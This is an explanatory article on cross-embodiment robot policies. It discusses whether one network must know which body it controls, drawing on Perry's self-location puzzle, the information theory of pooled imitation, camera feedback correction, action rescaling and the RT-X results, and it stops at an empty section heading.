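# Cross-embodiment robot policies and whether one network must know which body it controls

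## Robot policies, their bodies and the question of self-location

A cross-embodiment robot policy is one neural network that controls robots with different bodies. Roboticists build such networks because data from real robots is slow and expensive to collect, and a network that can learn from many kinds of robot has far more data available. This raises the engineering question of how the network produces the right movement for each body. It also bears on an older philosophical question about people, which is whether acting well requires a belief about which thing in the world one is.

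Suppose an engineer has two robot arms, each with a cup on the table in front of it. One is a Franka, a research arm with seven joints, and the other is a YAM, which has six. The engineer loads the same trained network weights onto the computer beside each arm and gives both the instruction "pick up the cup." If things go well, both arms lift their cups. But the identical weights have to produce different movements, because the arms differ in their lengths and joints and their cameras view the scene from different places.

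Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) came close to running this experiment in *LAP*. They trained a network called LAP-3B and ran it, with no further training, on four arms: a Franka set-up that had supplied part of the training data, a second Franka with an unfamiliar gripper and a different wrist camera arrangement, a YAM, and a seven-joint Kinova. Each arm attempted two tabletop tasks, such as putting an object into a container, twenty times each. On the three arms absent from the training data, LAP-3B completed more than half of its attempts on average. The published models from other groups that were tested on those three arms completed none. One of these models had done about as well as LAP-3B on the familiar Franka, but it failed every attempt on the Franka with the new gripper and camera arrangement.

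A policy succeeds more easily when its training data cover every body it is tested on. In *Dream4ACT* (2026), a policy with a single set of weights, trained jointly on data from several robots, placed a block correctly in 85% of real-world attempts on a two-armed Aloha-Agilex robot and in 90% on a Franka.

### What a policy computes

A policy is a function that takes what a robot senses, together with what a person has asked for, and returns the robot's next actions. In the notation of Zha and colleagues, slightly simplified,

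$$a_{t:t+H} = \pi_\theta(o_t, l), \qquad o_t = \{I_t^1, \ldots, I_t^n, s_t\}.$$

Here $l$ is the instruction and $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, which consists of images from $n$ cameras and a reading $s_t$ of the robot's own state. The output is a short run of commands from time $t$ to time $t+H$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while the robot works. (Many policies compute a probability distribution over actions and draw one from it, which makes no difference here.)

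This formula has no variable for the body. If the YAM and the Franka need different commands, the difference must come from the images, the state or the instruction. Otherwise the network outputs the same commands for both, and something downstream must turn them into different motions.

The state $s_t$ comes from proprioception, a robot's readings of its own joint positions and velocities. Engineers can pass these readings to the network raw or convert them first. Zha and colleagues convert them for LAP-3B, which receives the gripper's position and orientation, plus one value for open or closed, so this input does not indicate how many joints the arm has. LAP-3B's actions are also expressed in terms of the gripper, as displacements such as five centimetres forward with a slight tilt.

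An arm's motors turn its joints, so it cannot directly execute a command such as "five centimetres forward". A low-level controller, which is fast software, converts the policy's commands into motor torques. LAP-3B runs at 25 cycles a second, whereas a low-level controller may run at a thousand. The controller's code also contains the arm's dimensions. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of a gripper, so a six-joint arm usually has only a handful of ways to reach a given pose. A seven-joint arm can use its spare joint to swing its elbow while the gripper stays still, so its controller needs a rule for choosing among the possibilities. The same command therefore requires different calculations on the six-joint YAM and the seven-joint Franka, and in both cases they are done outside the network.

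Roboticists use the word "embodiment" for a robot's shape, joints and sensors, together with the way commands become motion. Two physically identical arms are therefore different embodiments if their software converts commands into motion differently.

A policy's weights are a file, which a laboratory can copy to as many robots as it likes. A running copy is one execution of those weights, connected to one robot's sensors and motors. The execution can happen far from the robot. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) kept their larger model on a cloud service, and the robots queried it over the network several times a second. One could say that policy was in a data centre or at a robot in a kitchen. The robot's location is usually the useful answer, because the camera images come from there and the commands take effect there.

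Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts as a model trained on images and text, much of it from the web, and is then trained on robot data to output actions. The starting model has already learned something about what a cup looks like and what "pick up" means, which it would learn slowly from robot data alone. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's Carolina Parada (2026) describes one VLA that controls both full humanoids and two-armed robots. It works with two-fingered grippers and with a five-fingered hand that has 22 degrees of freedom. A successor followed in November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable VLA.

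### Why laboratories pool their data

Language models can learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but robot policies have no similar supply of data, because hardly anyone records motor commands unless they are already doing robotics. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, report that Google's researchers spent 17 months and used 13 robots to gather roughly 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, an early robot policy whose dataset is well known. Data from one kind of arm also do not simply carry over to another, because each kind has its own joints, gripper and cameras.

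O'Neill and colleagues tried to get around this by pooling existing data. Their Open X-Embodiment dataset combines 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into one format. It holds more than a million recordings of real robots, called trajectories, from 22 embodiments, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones. They reasoned that any one laboratory's data are narrow, because the same few rooms and objects recur, while the combined data cover much more. Their RT-X models, trained on part of the collection, gave early evidence that data from one robot can improve another's performance.

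Twenty-two embodiments is still a small number, and the Franka accounts for more of the pooled datasets than any other robot. A laboratory can add new objects and rooms cheaply, and internet video supplies varied scenery, but adding a new embodiment means buying or building a robot. Zha and colleagues point out that training data is therefore unlikely ever to cover the range of possible bodies, so a policy for new robots has to generalize from a few dozen.

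Pooling data from different robots can also give the network conflicting training examples. A network trained only on Franka data can treat the Franka's peculiarities as fixed. Once YAM data are added, the same picture of a cup may come with different correct commands, and training will push the network toward both unless something distinguishes the cases or removes the difference between them.

### Four meanings of "which body"

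What has to be told apart is less obvious than it seems, because "which body is this?" can ask for quite different information.

Which body a network controls usually means which kind of robot it controls. A Franka and a YAM differ in their joints, the distances between those joints and what they can reach, and these differences hold for every Franka and YAM that leaves the factory.

The question may instead be about a robot's current physical condition. One Franka may have a bent finger or a heavy tool in its gripper while an otherwise identical one has neither, and a command that works on the unaltered arm may leave the other's gripper short of the cup. The second Franka in the LAP tests could be treated as a different kind of robot or as the same kind in a different condition. It is the same model of arm with different parts, but for a policy that depended on the old gripper and camera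 position, it might as well have been a different kind of robot. The classification matters little, but a policy can have excellent information about the kind of robot and still fail because this particular one has changed.

Robots can also differ in their controller settings, which are not visible from the outside. In the version of their data that O'Neill and colleagues used for training, every action is a list of seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for its opening. But each dataset kept the coordinate frame and control scheme of its original laboratory, so 0.05 in the first slot might mean "move five centimetres from here", "go to the point five centimetres from the base" or "travel at five centimetres a second". As a result, O'Neill and colleagues write, "the same action vector may induce very different motions for different robots." This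 may happen even with two robots of the same model in the same condition, if their owners have configured them differently.

Suppose two Frankas match in kind, condition and settings and stand side by side, each with a running copy of the same weights. Those facts are true of both robots, so they don't identify which one a given copy controls. This usually doesn't matter, because the cable carries each copy's commands to its own arm, whatever the network represents. The question becomes important when the right action depends on which arm the copy controls, as when the instruction is for the left arm to take the cup and the right arm to keep still.

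### The messy shopper

*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (John Perry, 1979) describes a standard philosophical example of someone who lacks this last sort of information. Perry followed a trail of sugar around a tall counter in a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him it was leaking. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, so he stopped following the trail and straightened the sack.

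Perry stopped when he came to believe that he himself was making a mess, and a belief that picks him out only by name or description can't explain why he stopped. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He could also have believed that John Perry was making a mess and gone on walking, if he had forgotten his own name. That belief explains his stopping only if we add that he believed he was John Perry, and the "he was" brings back the reference to himself that the name was meant to replace. Any other description has the same problem. If he had thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in the shop, he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher.

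Perry adds a variation with mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees a man with a leaking sack, does not recognise his own reflection, and thinks, "he is making a mess". This belief is true and is about Perry, who forms it by looking at himself. But it would have made him walk faster, and his reflection would have done the same.

Perry finally acquired a *de se* belief, which is a belief about oneself as oneself, of the sort a person expresses with "I". The philosopher David Lewis introduced the Latin term. The definition needs the words "as oneself" because, as the mirror case shows, a person can have a belief about himself without realizing that it is about himself. Perry called beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is "locating beliefs", but philosophers now more often speak of self-location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares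 the missing information to the "you are here" arrow on an otherwise correct map. The entry warns that this image can mislead, because the missing information need not be about a place. Perry knew where he was in the supermarket but not which shopper he was. For a robot, self-location can likewise mean information about which individual or body in the world is its own, as well as about its position in a room.

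Perry concluded that explanations of action need to separate what a person believes from the state the person is in. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which leads each of them to look into a cart. But they believe different things, because each one's belief is about a different shopper. Some philosophers deny that action requires any special first-person belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* (2024) surveys this dispute.

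### Information in the system and representation in the network

Perry could not act properly in the supermarket until he realised who he was. Whether a network in the two-table case must represent that it is a YAM before it can act properly is a separate question that needs different evidence.

One claim is that the system needs information about the body, where "system" means everything between the instruction and the moving arm: the network, the low-level controller, the calibration files and the cables. With the system defined this broadly, the claim is close to trivial, because if nothing in it reflects the lengths of the YAM arm's links, the gripper will reach the cup only by luck.

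The other claim, that the network represents itself, does not follow. The arm's link lengths may be stored in a controller file that the network never receives, while the network outputs "five centimetres forward" for every arm. Even when information about the body does enter the network, it may do so in the same way as information about any other object. A white arm in the picture will affect the network's internal states, but so will a red cup, and that does not mean the network represents the cup as itself. To count as self-representation, an internal state that varies with the robot's identity would at least have to mark that robot as the one the network's commands move, and whether that would be enough is debatable.

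Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, complains that a number of readers took him to require an inner "I" or "now" in the mind of anyone who acts, which he says he never claimed. His example is a man at a bar who sees a full mug arrive, reaches out and drinks. The man has learned by sight something about himself, that there is a beer in front of *him*, but he needs no inner word for himself to use it, because he always sees from where his own eyes are and always reaches with his own arm. Perry and the logician Jon Barwise called this feature efficiency, meaning that one type of movement works for many agents because each performs it from his own position. In Perry's example, "We all scratch our different backs in the same way", since each person reaches for his own back.

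One set of weights running on a hundred identical Frankas looks like a good example of efficiency. If each camera is on the robot's own wrist, "the cup is ahead, so move ahead" works on all of them, and no copy needs to represent which Franka it is running on. But this depends on the robots having the same design. Perry likewise says that reaching for the mug works for anyone with arms, hands and lips, and he credits nature with reusing one design across the members of a species. Cross-embodiment policies give up that assumption. The YAM and the Franka have different designs, so a movement that is right for one may be wrong for the other, even if both share a point of view. Efficiency may therefore explain why a policy can ignore which individual robot it controls, but it cannot by itself explain how a policy copes with a different kind of body.

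### Where the information could come from

Something else has to make up the difference, and the possible sources are few.

A policy's sensor data may already indicate which body it controls. A camera image that includes the robot's arm shows a good deal about the arm's shape, and joint readings can show more. Zha and colleagues gave LAP-3B no input that names or describes the robot, so it has to rely on sensor data for whatever it adjusts from one robot to another.

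Alternatively, engineers can give the network this information directly. They can use a robot label, which names the robot or its data source, or a body description, which states physical properties such as link lengths or masses. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) places text before the instruction that specifies the current robot and its control convention.

A third possibility is to deal with the body outside the shared network. Engineers can give each kind of robot its own action head, an output module that turns the network's internal state into commands for that robot. They can also normalise the actions, which means rescaling every robot's actions to a common range for training and undoing the rescaling with the robot's own statistics when it acts. Or they can standardise conventions beforehand. The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this for joint axes, coordinate frames and grippers,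 so that demonstrations from different robots share one representation of action.

Finally, a policy can estimate which body it controls from an interaction history, a record of commands and the motions that followed them. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, whose control software estimates hidden conditions from the recent past and adjusts the gait within a fraction of a second.

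Training the network further on the new robot avoids the problem. Parada reports that a smaller Gemini model typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. The new robot then runs on different weights, so the case of the two cups no longer arises in its original form.

These sources give different information about which body the policy controls. The label "Franka" identifies the kind of robot but does not indicate that a finger is bent. A photograph may show the bent finger, but it cannot show whether a command of 0.05 stands for a distance or a speed. A record of past movement can reveal both if the robot has moved enough to expose the difference, but the robot has to start moving before that record exists.

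## When one network needs information about the body it controls

Most cross-embodiment policies learn by imitation. A person operates each robot through a task while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands, and training then adjusts the network to produce similar commands from similar readings. Someone steering a Franka can see that it is a Franka and soon notices how far it moves for a given command. The recorded commands depend on that knowledge, but the network has to reproduce them from inputs that may not contain it.

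### What the network learns from pooled demonstrations

Let $b$ be the body, including its controller settings, and let $o$, $l$ and $a$ be the observation, the instruction and the action. People don't always do a task the same way, so let $\pi_b(a \mid o,l)$ be the probability that a demonstrator working with body $b$ chooses action $a$ given $o$ and $l$. Suppose engineers train one network on pooled demonstrations from all their robots, without robot labels.

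A standard way to score the network is log-loss. If the network gave probability $q(a \mid o,l)$ to the action the demonstrator took, its loss is $-\log q(a \mid o,l)$, which is small when that probability was high. The average loss over the pool has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(a \mid o,l)] = H(a \mid o,l) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid o,l)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid o,l)\big)\big].$$

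The conditional entropy $H(a \mid o,l)$ measures how unpredictable the demonstrated action remains for anyone who has only the observation and the instruction. No network with those inputs can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the network's probabilities lie from the actual frequencies $p$ in the pool, and it is zero only when they match. The best possible network therefore reproduces those frequencies. Sorting the demonstrations by body gives

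$$\pi^*(a \mid o,l) = \sum_b p(b \mid o,l)\,\pi_b(a \mid o,l).$$

This ideal policy is a mixture of what the demonstrators did on each body. The weight $p(b \mid o,l)$ is the share of the training data matching $o$ and $l$ that came from body $b$. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, give the same mixture for robots that differ in their controllers. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, had already proved the general result for any student that imitates a teacher who has information the student lacks. They call the resulting difference between the teacher's and student's policies the imitation gap.

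The weights depend on the training data, and the robot being controlled affects them only through $o$. If nine tenths of the training data matching $o$ came from Frankas and $o$ does not distinguish the arms, the ideal policy behaves like a Franka demonstrator nine times in ten, even when it is running on a YAM. A robot that contributed no data has no term in the sum. The network can still control that robot well if it resembles the training robots in relevant ways, but the formula does not guarantee this.

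### How much the body is worth

Now suppose the engineers add the body to the network's inputs. The lowest achievable loss drops from $H(a \mid o,l)$ to $H(a \mid o,l,b)$, and the difference is

$$I(a;b \mid o,l) = H(a \mid o,l) - H(a \mid o,l,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

This quantity is the conditional mutual information between action and body, a natural measure of how much the extra input helps. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) considered all measures of how much side information improves a prediction, requiring only that processing the data not increase the measured benefit. When the predicted quantity has three or more possible values, mutual information is the only such measure, apart from a choice of units.

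The last expression in the formula shows that the saving is zero exactly when every body still possible, given the observation and the instruction, calls for the same distribution of actions. The observation can meet this condition by identifying the robot, but it does not have to. If it narrows 22 bodies down to three that need the same command, a label saying which of the three is present would save nothing.

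A small saving can matter a lot because the formula averages over every moment in the data. Two grippers might need identical commands for 99 steps out of 100 and conflicting ones at the step where the fingers close. If knowing the gripper saves one bit at that step, the average saving is only 0.01 bits per step, but a policy without that information might drop every cup.

Knowing the body can also greatly improve the network's predictions without being necessary for the task. The formula measures how well the network predicts the demonstrators' actions, which partly reflect habit. If one laboratory's staff always lift mugs by the handle and another's, using a different arm, always lift them by the rim, the body predicts the grip even though both arms could use either one.

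### Two robots and one image

Suppose robots A and B are equally common in the training data, and their cameras return the same image of a cup slightly to the right of the gripper. Robot A needs a command of +2 cm and robot B needs −2 cm, because A's laboratory recorded rightward motion as positive and B's recorded it as negative. The image does not show which convention applies.

Here each body has exactly one right action, and no two bodies share the same one, so the mutual information between body and right action equals the uncertainty about the body. With two equally likely robots, that is one bit.

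Many policies learn by minimising squared error instead of log-loss, and output a single action. If the policy outputs $x$, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x+2)^2 = x^2 + 4,$$

which is smallest at $x = 0$. The trained policy leaves the gripper where it is, which no demonstrator ever did and which works for neither robot.

An imperfect cue helps considerably. Say robot A usually stands on a dark table and robot B on a light one, and the colour matches the robot nine times in ten. For a dark table the best output becomes

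$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 1.6 \text{ cm},$$

and for a light table it is −1.6 cm. When the colour matches, the gripper moves the right way and stops 0.4 cm short. The remaining uncertainty about the body is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1$, or about 0.47 bits, so the cue has removed slightly more than half of it. The average squared error falls from 4 to 1.44 square centimetres. But in the one case in ten where the colour misleads, the gripper moves 1.6 cm the wrong way and ends 3.6 cm from its target. It would have been better off standing still.

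### Policies that sample an action

A policy trained with squared error outputs zero in this example because the mean action minimizes that error. Many recent policies instead use diffusion or flow matching, techniques from image generation, to turn random noise into an action.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) describes the flow-matching version. Training blends a demonstrated action $a$ with random noise $z$ to get $ta + (1-t)z$, for a random $t$ between 0 and 1. Given the blend and the observation, the network learns to predict $a - z$, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy draws new noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps, nine in most of the paper's experiments. Different noise can lead to different actions, so an ideal policy of this kind samples from the mixture instead of averaging it.

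Such a policy can produce either robot's action, but sampling adds no information about which one is needed. For robots A and B without the table cue, it would output +2 cm half the time and −2 cm half the time, whichever robot it was controlling. If the gripper has to end within a centimetre of the target, the success rate rises from zero to 50%, but the average squared error doubles from 4 to 8 because the wrong draws miss by 4 cm. With the table cue, the ideal sampler is right 82% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$), whereas a policy that always chose the likelier robot's action would be right 90% of the time.

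Repeated sampling can also make an agent move back and forth, as in an example from Weihs and colleagues. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it. The student can see only a short distance, so by imitating the teacher it learns to step left or right with equal probability until it sees an end of the corridor. It would do better to pick a direction, keep going, and turn round if the goal was not there, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it never has to search. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) proposes a method for this problem that balances exploration against copying the expert. Like the student, a robot policy that samples a new action at every step without remembering the last one could move toward the cup and then back again.

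Trained diffusion policies often fall short of the ideal sampler. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block round to a target orientation. They started the block exactly half a turn away, so clockwise and anticlockwise pushing were equally good, and paired every training demonstration with its mirror image. They trained ten policies from different random seeds. On average, each policy made 97.6% of its attempts in one direction, and that direction varied from seed to seed.

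Zhang and colleagues trace this to the noise. At high noise levels, a clockwise push looks much like an anticlockwise one, so the best prediction lies between the two. As the noise decreases, the prediction should move toward one of them. An ideal calculation from the same demonstrations did this and kept both directions, but the trained networks responded only 5.6% as strongly at the point where the two should separate. Small chance effects of training then sent almost every attempt in the same direction.

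Either direction turns the block, so the collapse only made those policies less varied. With robots A and B, a similar collapse would produce a policy that works on one robot and fails on the other, and which robot it works on might depend on the random seed. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which matches similar noise with similar actions during training, makes both directions available again. For robots A and B, it would only make the policy choose at random between the two robots' actions again.

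Pan and colleagues found that, across 28 common benchmarks, flow policies did better than squared-error policies on only a few tasks, mostly ones needing high precision, and that an ability to represent several alternative actions did not explain the advantage. Replacing a flow policy's random draw with the mean of 64 draws lowered its success rate only slightly, from 80% to 76% on a difficult tool-hanging task. Averaging did little harm there because the sampled actions formed a single cluster. The results therefore don't show that this ability is unimportant when two robots need opposite commands, because the mean of the draws is then zero, which is useless to both robots.

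### Learning from rewards

A policy does not have to copy demonstrators. In reinforcement learning it tries actions, usually in simulation, and training makes the actions that earn more reward more likely. This changes what ignorance of the body costs. Let $R_b(a)$ be the expected reward for action $a$ on body $b$ in the situation at hand. For a single decision, information about the body is then worth

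$$\sum_b p(b \mid o,l)\max_a R_b(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_b p(b \mid o,l)\,R_b(a),$$

which is the reward from choosing the best action for each body, minus the reward from the best single action for all of them. This can be zero when the mutual information is not. If gripping a mug by the rim works on both laboratories' arms, a reward-trained policy can use the rim everywhere and lose nothing.

Weihs and colleagues use an example to show how imitating a teacher differs from maximizing reward. An agent faces four doors. One opens only with a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change each time. A teacher who can tell which door gives 2 always opens it. A student who can't tell, and who imitates the teacher, opens one of those three doors at random and averages −2/3. The student would do best to learn the code and get 1 every time,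 but imitation can't teach this because the teacher never opens that door. Reinforcement learning could, though Weihs and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to find a long code by chance.

*Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) describes walking policies trained in simulation on randomly varied bodies without being told which body they control. These policies can usually handle different bodies, but they move cautiously and don't use everything the robot can do. He and Xu similarly think that training for the worst case is worthwhile when the target robot is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise sacrifices performance unnecessarily.

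In some conflicts between bodies, no command that is safe on both completes the task. The only safe command for both robots A and B is zero, and a robot that receives only zero never reaches the cup. If the penalty for a wrong move is larger than the reward for a right one, a reward-trained policy without memory will learn to stand still, as the squared-error policy did.

### Correcting errors by watching

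The calculations so far treat each command as a single attempt, but a robot with a camera can look again and correct its motion. *Visual Servoing* (Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke, 2016) describes the established methods for controlling a robot's motion from camera data.

Suppose a policy measures the distance $e$ from gripper to cup and commands a movement of that length. The robot actually moves $k$ times as far as commanded, where $k$ depends on its body and controller. The distance left is

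$$e_{\text{new}} = (1-k)\,e,$$

which shrinks with every repetition as long as $k$ is between 0 and 2. A robot that moves only 70% as far as commanded starts 10 cm away and is then 3 cm, 0.9 cm and 0.27 cm away. One that moves 50% too far overshoots by 5 cm, comes back too far by 2.5 cm, and also closes in. The policy never estimates $k$. It applies the same rule to both robots, and the camera shows whatever error is left.

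*Convergence of Hybrid Visual Servoing as a Gradient Flow* (2026) gives a more general guarantee for camera-guided motion. A robot that starts within a suitable region reaches its goal if the relative error in its commanded motion stays below 1 throughout. A wrong scale $k$ produces an error of $|1-k|$, so the same range from 0 to 2 is safe. The paper also considers a robot whose software has slightly wrong values for the camera's optics and misplaces the camera on the arm by 5 mm and one degree. In one test case, the condition held until these errors were about five times as large.

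Feedback can even make an averaged policy succeed. Suppose one robot moves exactly as far as commanded and another moves 70% as far. To cover 10 cm, a demonstrator commands 10 cm on the first and about 14.3 cm on the second. A squared-error policy that can't distinguish them learns to command about 12.1 cm, which overshoots by about 2.1 cm on the first robot and falls short by 1.5 cm on the second. After three corrections, both grippers are within roughly a millimetre of the cup. Both robots succeed even though the mutual information between action and body is positive throughout.

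A reversed sign, by contrast, corresponds to $k = -1$, and the formula then doubles the error at each step. A policy that had learned robot A's convention would move robot B's gripper from 2 cm off target to 4 cm and then 8 cm, even though the camera would show the error growing.

Feedback can also come too late to correct an error. Many policies output a sequence of commands and don't use a new image until the robot has carried them out, so an error can grow in the meantime. If the first movement knocks the cup off the table, later images won't help.

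### Four cases

The body's effect on a shared network falls into four cases, each produced by a small change to the example of robots A and B.

If the cup is straight ahead, both robots need a sideways command of zero, so the sign convention makes no difference. The same pair of robots can therefore need conflicting commands at one moment in a task and matching commands at the next.

If the cup is to the right, the engineers can still remove the conflict by reversing the sign of all robot B's recorded actions before training and reversing the network's output whenever it controls B. The network then learns +2 cm for both robots, and the mutual information drops from one bit to zero. The information about the body still exists outside the network. He and Xu explain the success of shared navigation policies this way. These policies have controlled wheeled, four-legged and flying robots, including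 some that were not in the training data. The network outputs a waypoint or a velocity, and each robot's onboard controller works out how to roll, walk or fly. Arms and hands are harder to treat this way. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that converting a shared target into one robot's motion does not ensure that the robot can reach it or will make suitable contact with the object.

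In the third case the engineers leave the signs alone, but the camera can see the arms, and A is silver while B is white. Each image now identifies the robot, so an ideal policy can give each robot its own command without a label. A real network still has to learn to tell the robots apart, and it may learn to use something less dependable than the arm's colour. He and Xu describe evidence that when the pooled datasets are narrow and unlike each other, policies learn shortcut features that separate the datasets, and generalise badly. For example, if A was always at a dark table during training and B at a light one, a policy that relied on the table's colour would send B the wrong command if B were moved to a dark table.

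The original example is the remaining case, in which the difference is hidden and matters. More demonstrations of the same kind or a larger network would not help, because even the ideal policy with the same inputs is a mixture. The network needs another input, and Yang and colleagues found that a record of earlier movements made their pooled policy much more successful. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) gives conditions under which a learner with access to its own history can eventually match, or nearly match, an expert who had the hidden information from the start. One condition is that the history distinguishes the possibilities. A robot with a weak motor and a robot with a strong one may lift an empty cup in exactly the same way, in which case the record of that lift does not help predict what will happen when the cup is full.

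## How output scaling, robot-specific modules and controllers settle the body

Reversing the sign of robot B's actions outside the network accounts for a fact about the robot's body without giving the network any information about it. Most cross-embodiment policies rely on such arrangements, often several at once. An engineer or a settings file, rather than the network, usually selects the right ones for each robot.

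### From camera image to gripper

The RT-X models of O'Neill and colleagues follow a fairly simple path from image to motor. RT-1-X is a 35-million-parameter network designed for robotics, and RT-2-X is a vision-language-action model (VLA) whose main version has 55 billion parameters. Both receive images from one camera and a language instruction, but no robot label or joint readings.

The output consists of the seven gripper numbers described earlier, plus an eighth value that ends the attempt. O'Neill and colleagues divide each number's range into 256 equal bins, and the network picks a bin. RT-2-X writes its choices as text, for example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", so a model built to produce words can produce movements in the same way.

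A bin number becomes a distance only when combined with a range. O'Neill and colleagues rescaled each dataset's actions before sorting them into bins, and software undoes the rescaling according to the robot in use. The robot's own controller then works out how to move the joints. Suppose that robot $r$'s recorded forward movements run from $m_r$ to $M_r$ and that the network picks bin $j$, numbered from 0 to 255. A simple version of the conversion takes the middle of the bin:

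$$a_r = m_r + \frac{j + 0.5}{256}\,(M_r - m_r).$$

Suppose arm P's forward movements range from −5 to +5 cm per command and arm Q's from −2 to +2 cm. If the network outputs bin 192 for both, P's gripper moves forward 2.5 cm and Q's moves 1 cm. The motions differ only because of the four range limits stored in a settings file.

Bin 192 means roughly "half as far forward as this arm ever goes in one command". This scaling is useful if the two laboratories recorded motion in different units, or if P's operators drove their arm faster. It is less useful if both grippers are 1 cm from a cup, because P then needs bin 153 and Q needs bin 192. In that case the network has to distinguish the arms only because the engineers rescaled two sets of numbers that were already in centimetres.

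Lopsided ranges cause a similar problem. If Q's recorded movements ranged from −1 to +3 cm because its cups always stood in front of it, "no movement" would be bin 64 for Q but bin 128 for P.

The ranges also have to belong to the right robot. If someone loads P's range while the network is controlling Q, every movement is 2.5 times the intended size. A robot that corrects its errors by camera can cope with movements only up to twice the intended size, so Q fails. Each correction overshoots and leaves an error 1.5 times as large as the last, at least until the gripper reaches its maximum step. If someone loads Q's range for P, every movement is 0.4 times the intended size, and P's gripper reaches the cup slowly.

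### Choosing the ends of the range

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a seven-billion-parameter VLA with public weights, trained on 970,000 demonstrations from the Open X-Embodiment collection. It keeps the 256 bins but sets the ends of each range at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the data, whereas earlier models in this line used the smallest and largest values. The change is meant to keep a few extreme values from stretching the range so much that the bins become coarse.

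Suppose arm P's recordings contain one 50 cm jerk in each direction, perhaps from a tracking error. If the smallest and largest values set the range, each bin grows from 0.04 cm to 0.4 cm, and all of P's ordinary movements fall into about 26 of the 256 bins. That would make it harder for the policy to close the robot's fingers around a thin handle. If percentiles set the range instead, the jerks hardly matter, but the policy can no longer command the rare large movements outside that range, even deliberate ones.

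OpenVLA's developers also limited the range of bodies in the training data. They kept only datasets in which a single arm takes gripper commands and at least one camera views the scene from outside, so the network never trained on two-armed or walking robots. OpenVLA beat the much larger RT-2-X by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks, but the two models differ in too many ways for this result to measure the benefit of the percentiles.

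### Directions stayed inside the network

Rescaling changes the size of each number, but it does not rotate a coordinate frame or convert a velocity into a distance. The differences in frame and control scheme that O'Neill and colleagues had left between the datasets therefore remained. The settings file sets the scale of each movement, but the network must infer from its inputs which coordinate frame the numbers use and what quantity they represent.

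The inputs may well have been enough for the network to infer the direction of each robot's axes. RT-X used the same kinds of robot and test set-ups as the original datasets, so the camera usually showed a familiar arm on a familiar table. The instructions could have helped too, if their phrasing differed between laboratories. Any of these cues would let a network learn that a positive value means left in pictures like these. The cues would mislead the network if someone redefined the axes in software.

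### The RT-X results of 2023

O'Neill and colleagues ran 3,600 trials on six robots. For five small datasets, they compared RT-1-X with the policy that each dataset's creators had developed for their own robot. RT-1-X did better on four of the five, and its mean success rate was 50% higher. RT-1-X seems to have been too small for the larger datasets. On Google's robot, it succeeded in 73% of attempts, while the same network trained on that robot alone succeeded in 92%. RT-2-X, with 55 billion parameters, reached 91%.

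O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether a robot could learn skills from another robot's data. The Google Robot had plenty of training data, but none for certain objects and skills that appeared in Bridge, a dataset recorded on a small arm called the WidowX. They tested the Google Robot on these tasks. RT-2, trained on Google Robot data and web data, succeeded 27.3% of the time. RT-2-X, which added data from the other robots, succeeded 75.8% of the time. When they retrained RT-2-X without Bridge, its success rate fell to 42.8%.

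Bridge therefore accounts for 33 of the 48.5 points gained, and the remaining 15.5 came with the other robots' data. This is good evidence that a network can learn something from one arm's demonstrations that another arm can use. That was an open question in 2023, and laboratories have since largely taken the answer for granted.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether the network distinguished the two robots. The network had to turn something it learned from the WidowX into a movement expressed in the Google Robot's action values. How much adjustment this took depends on how much the two robots' conventions differ, which can't be determined from a success rate. The network could have reused the WidowX pattern almost unchanged if the conventions were similar. If they were very different, it must have responded to something in the picture, but this could have been the room behind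 the arm. In either case, the task doesn't require the network to represent the robot in the picture as its own.

A network may also be able to work out an arm's conventions from recent images. In a smaller comparison, a five-billion-parameter version of RT-2-X succeeded on 14.5% of these tasks when it saw only the current image and on 44.4% when it had a short history of images. The earlier images show how the arm has just moved, but they also show what the objects have done, and the experiment didn't separate these explanations. O'Neill and colleagues did not test robots absent from the training data.

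### One output module for each kind of robot

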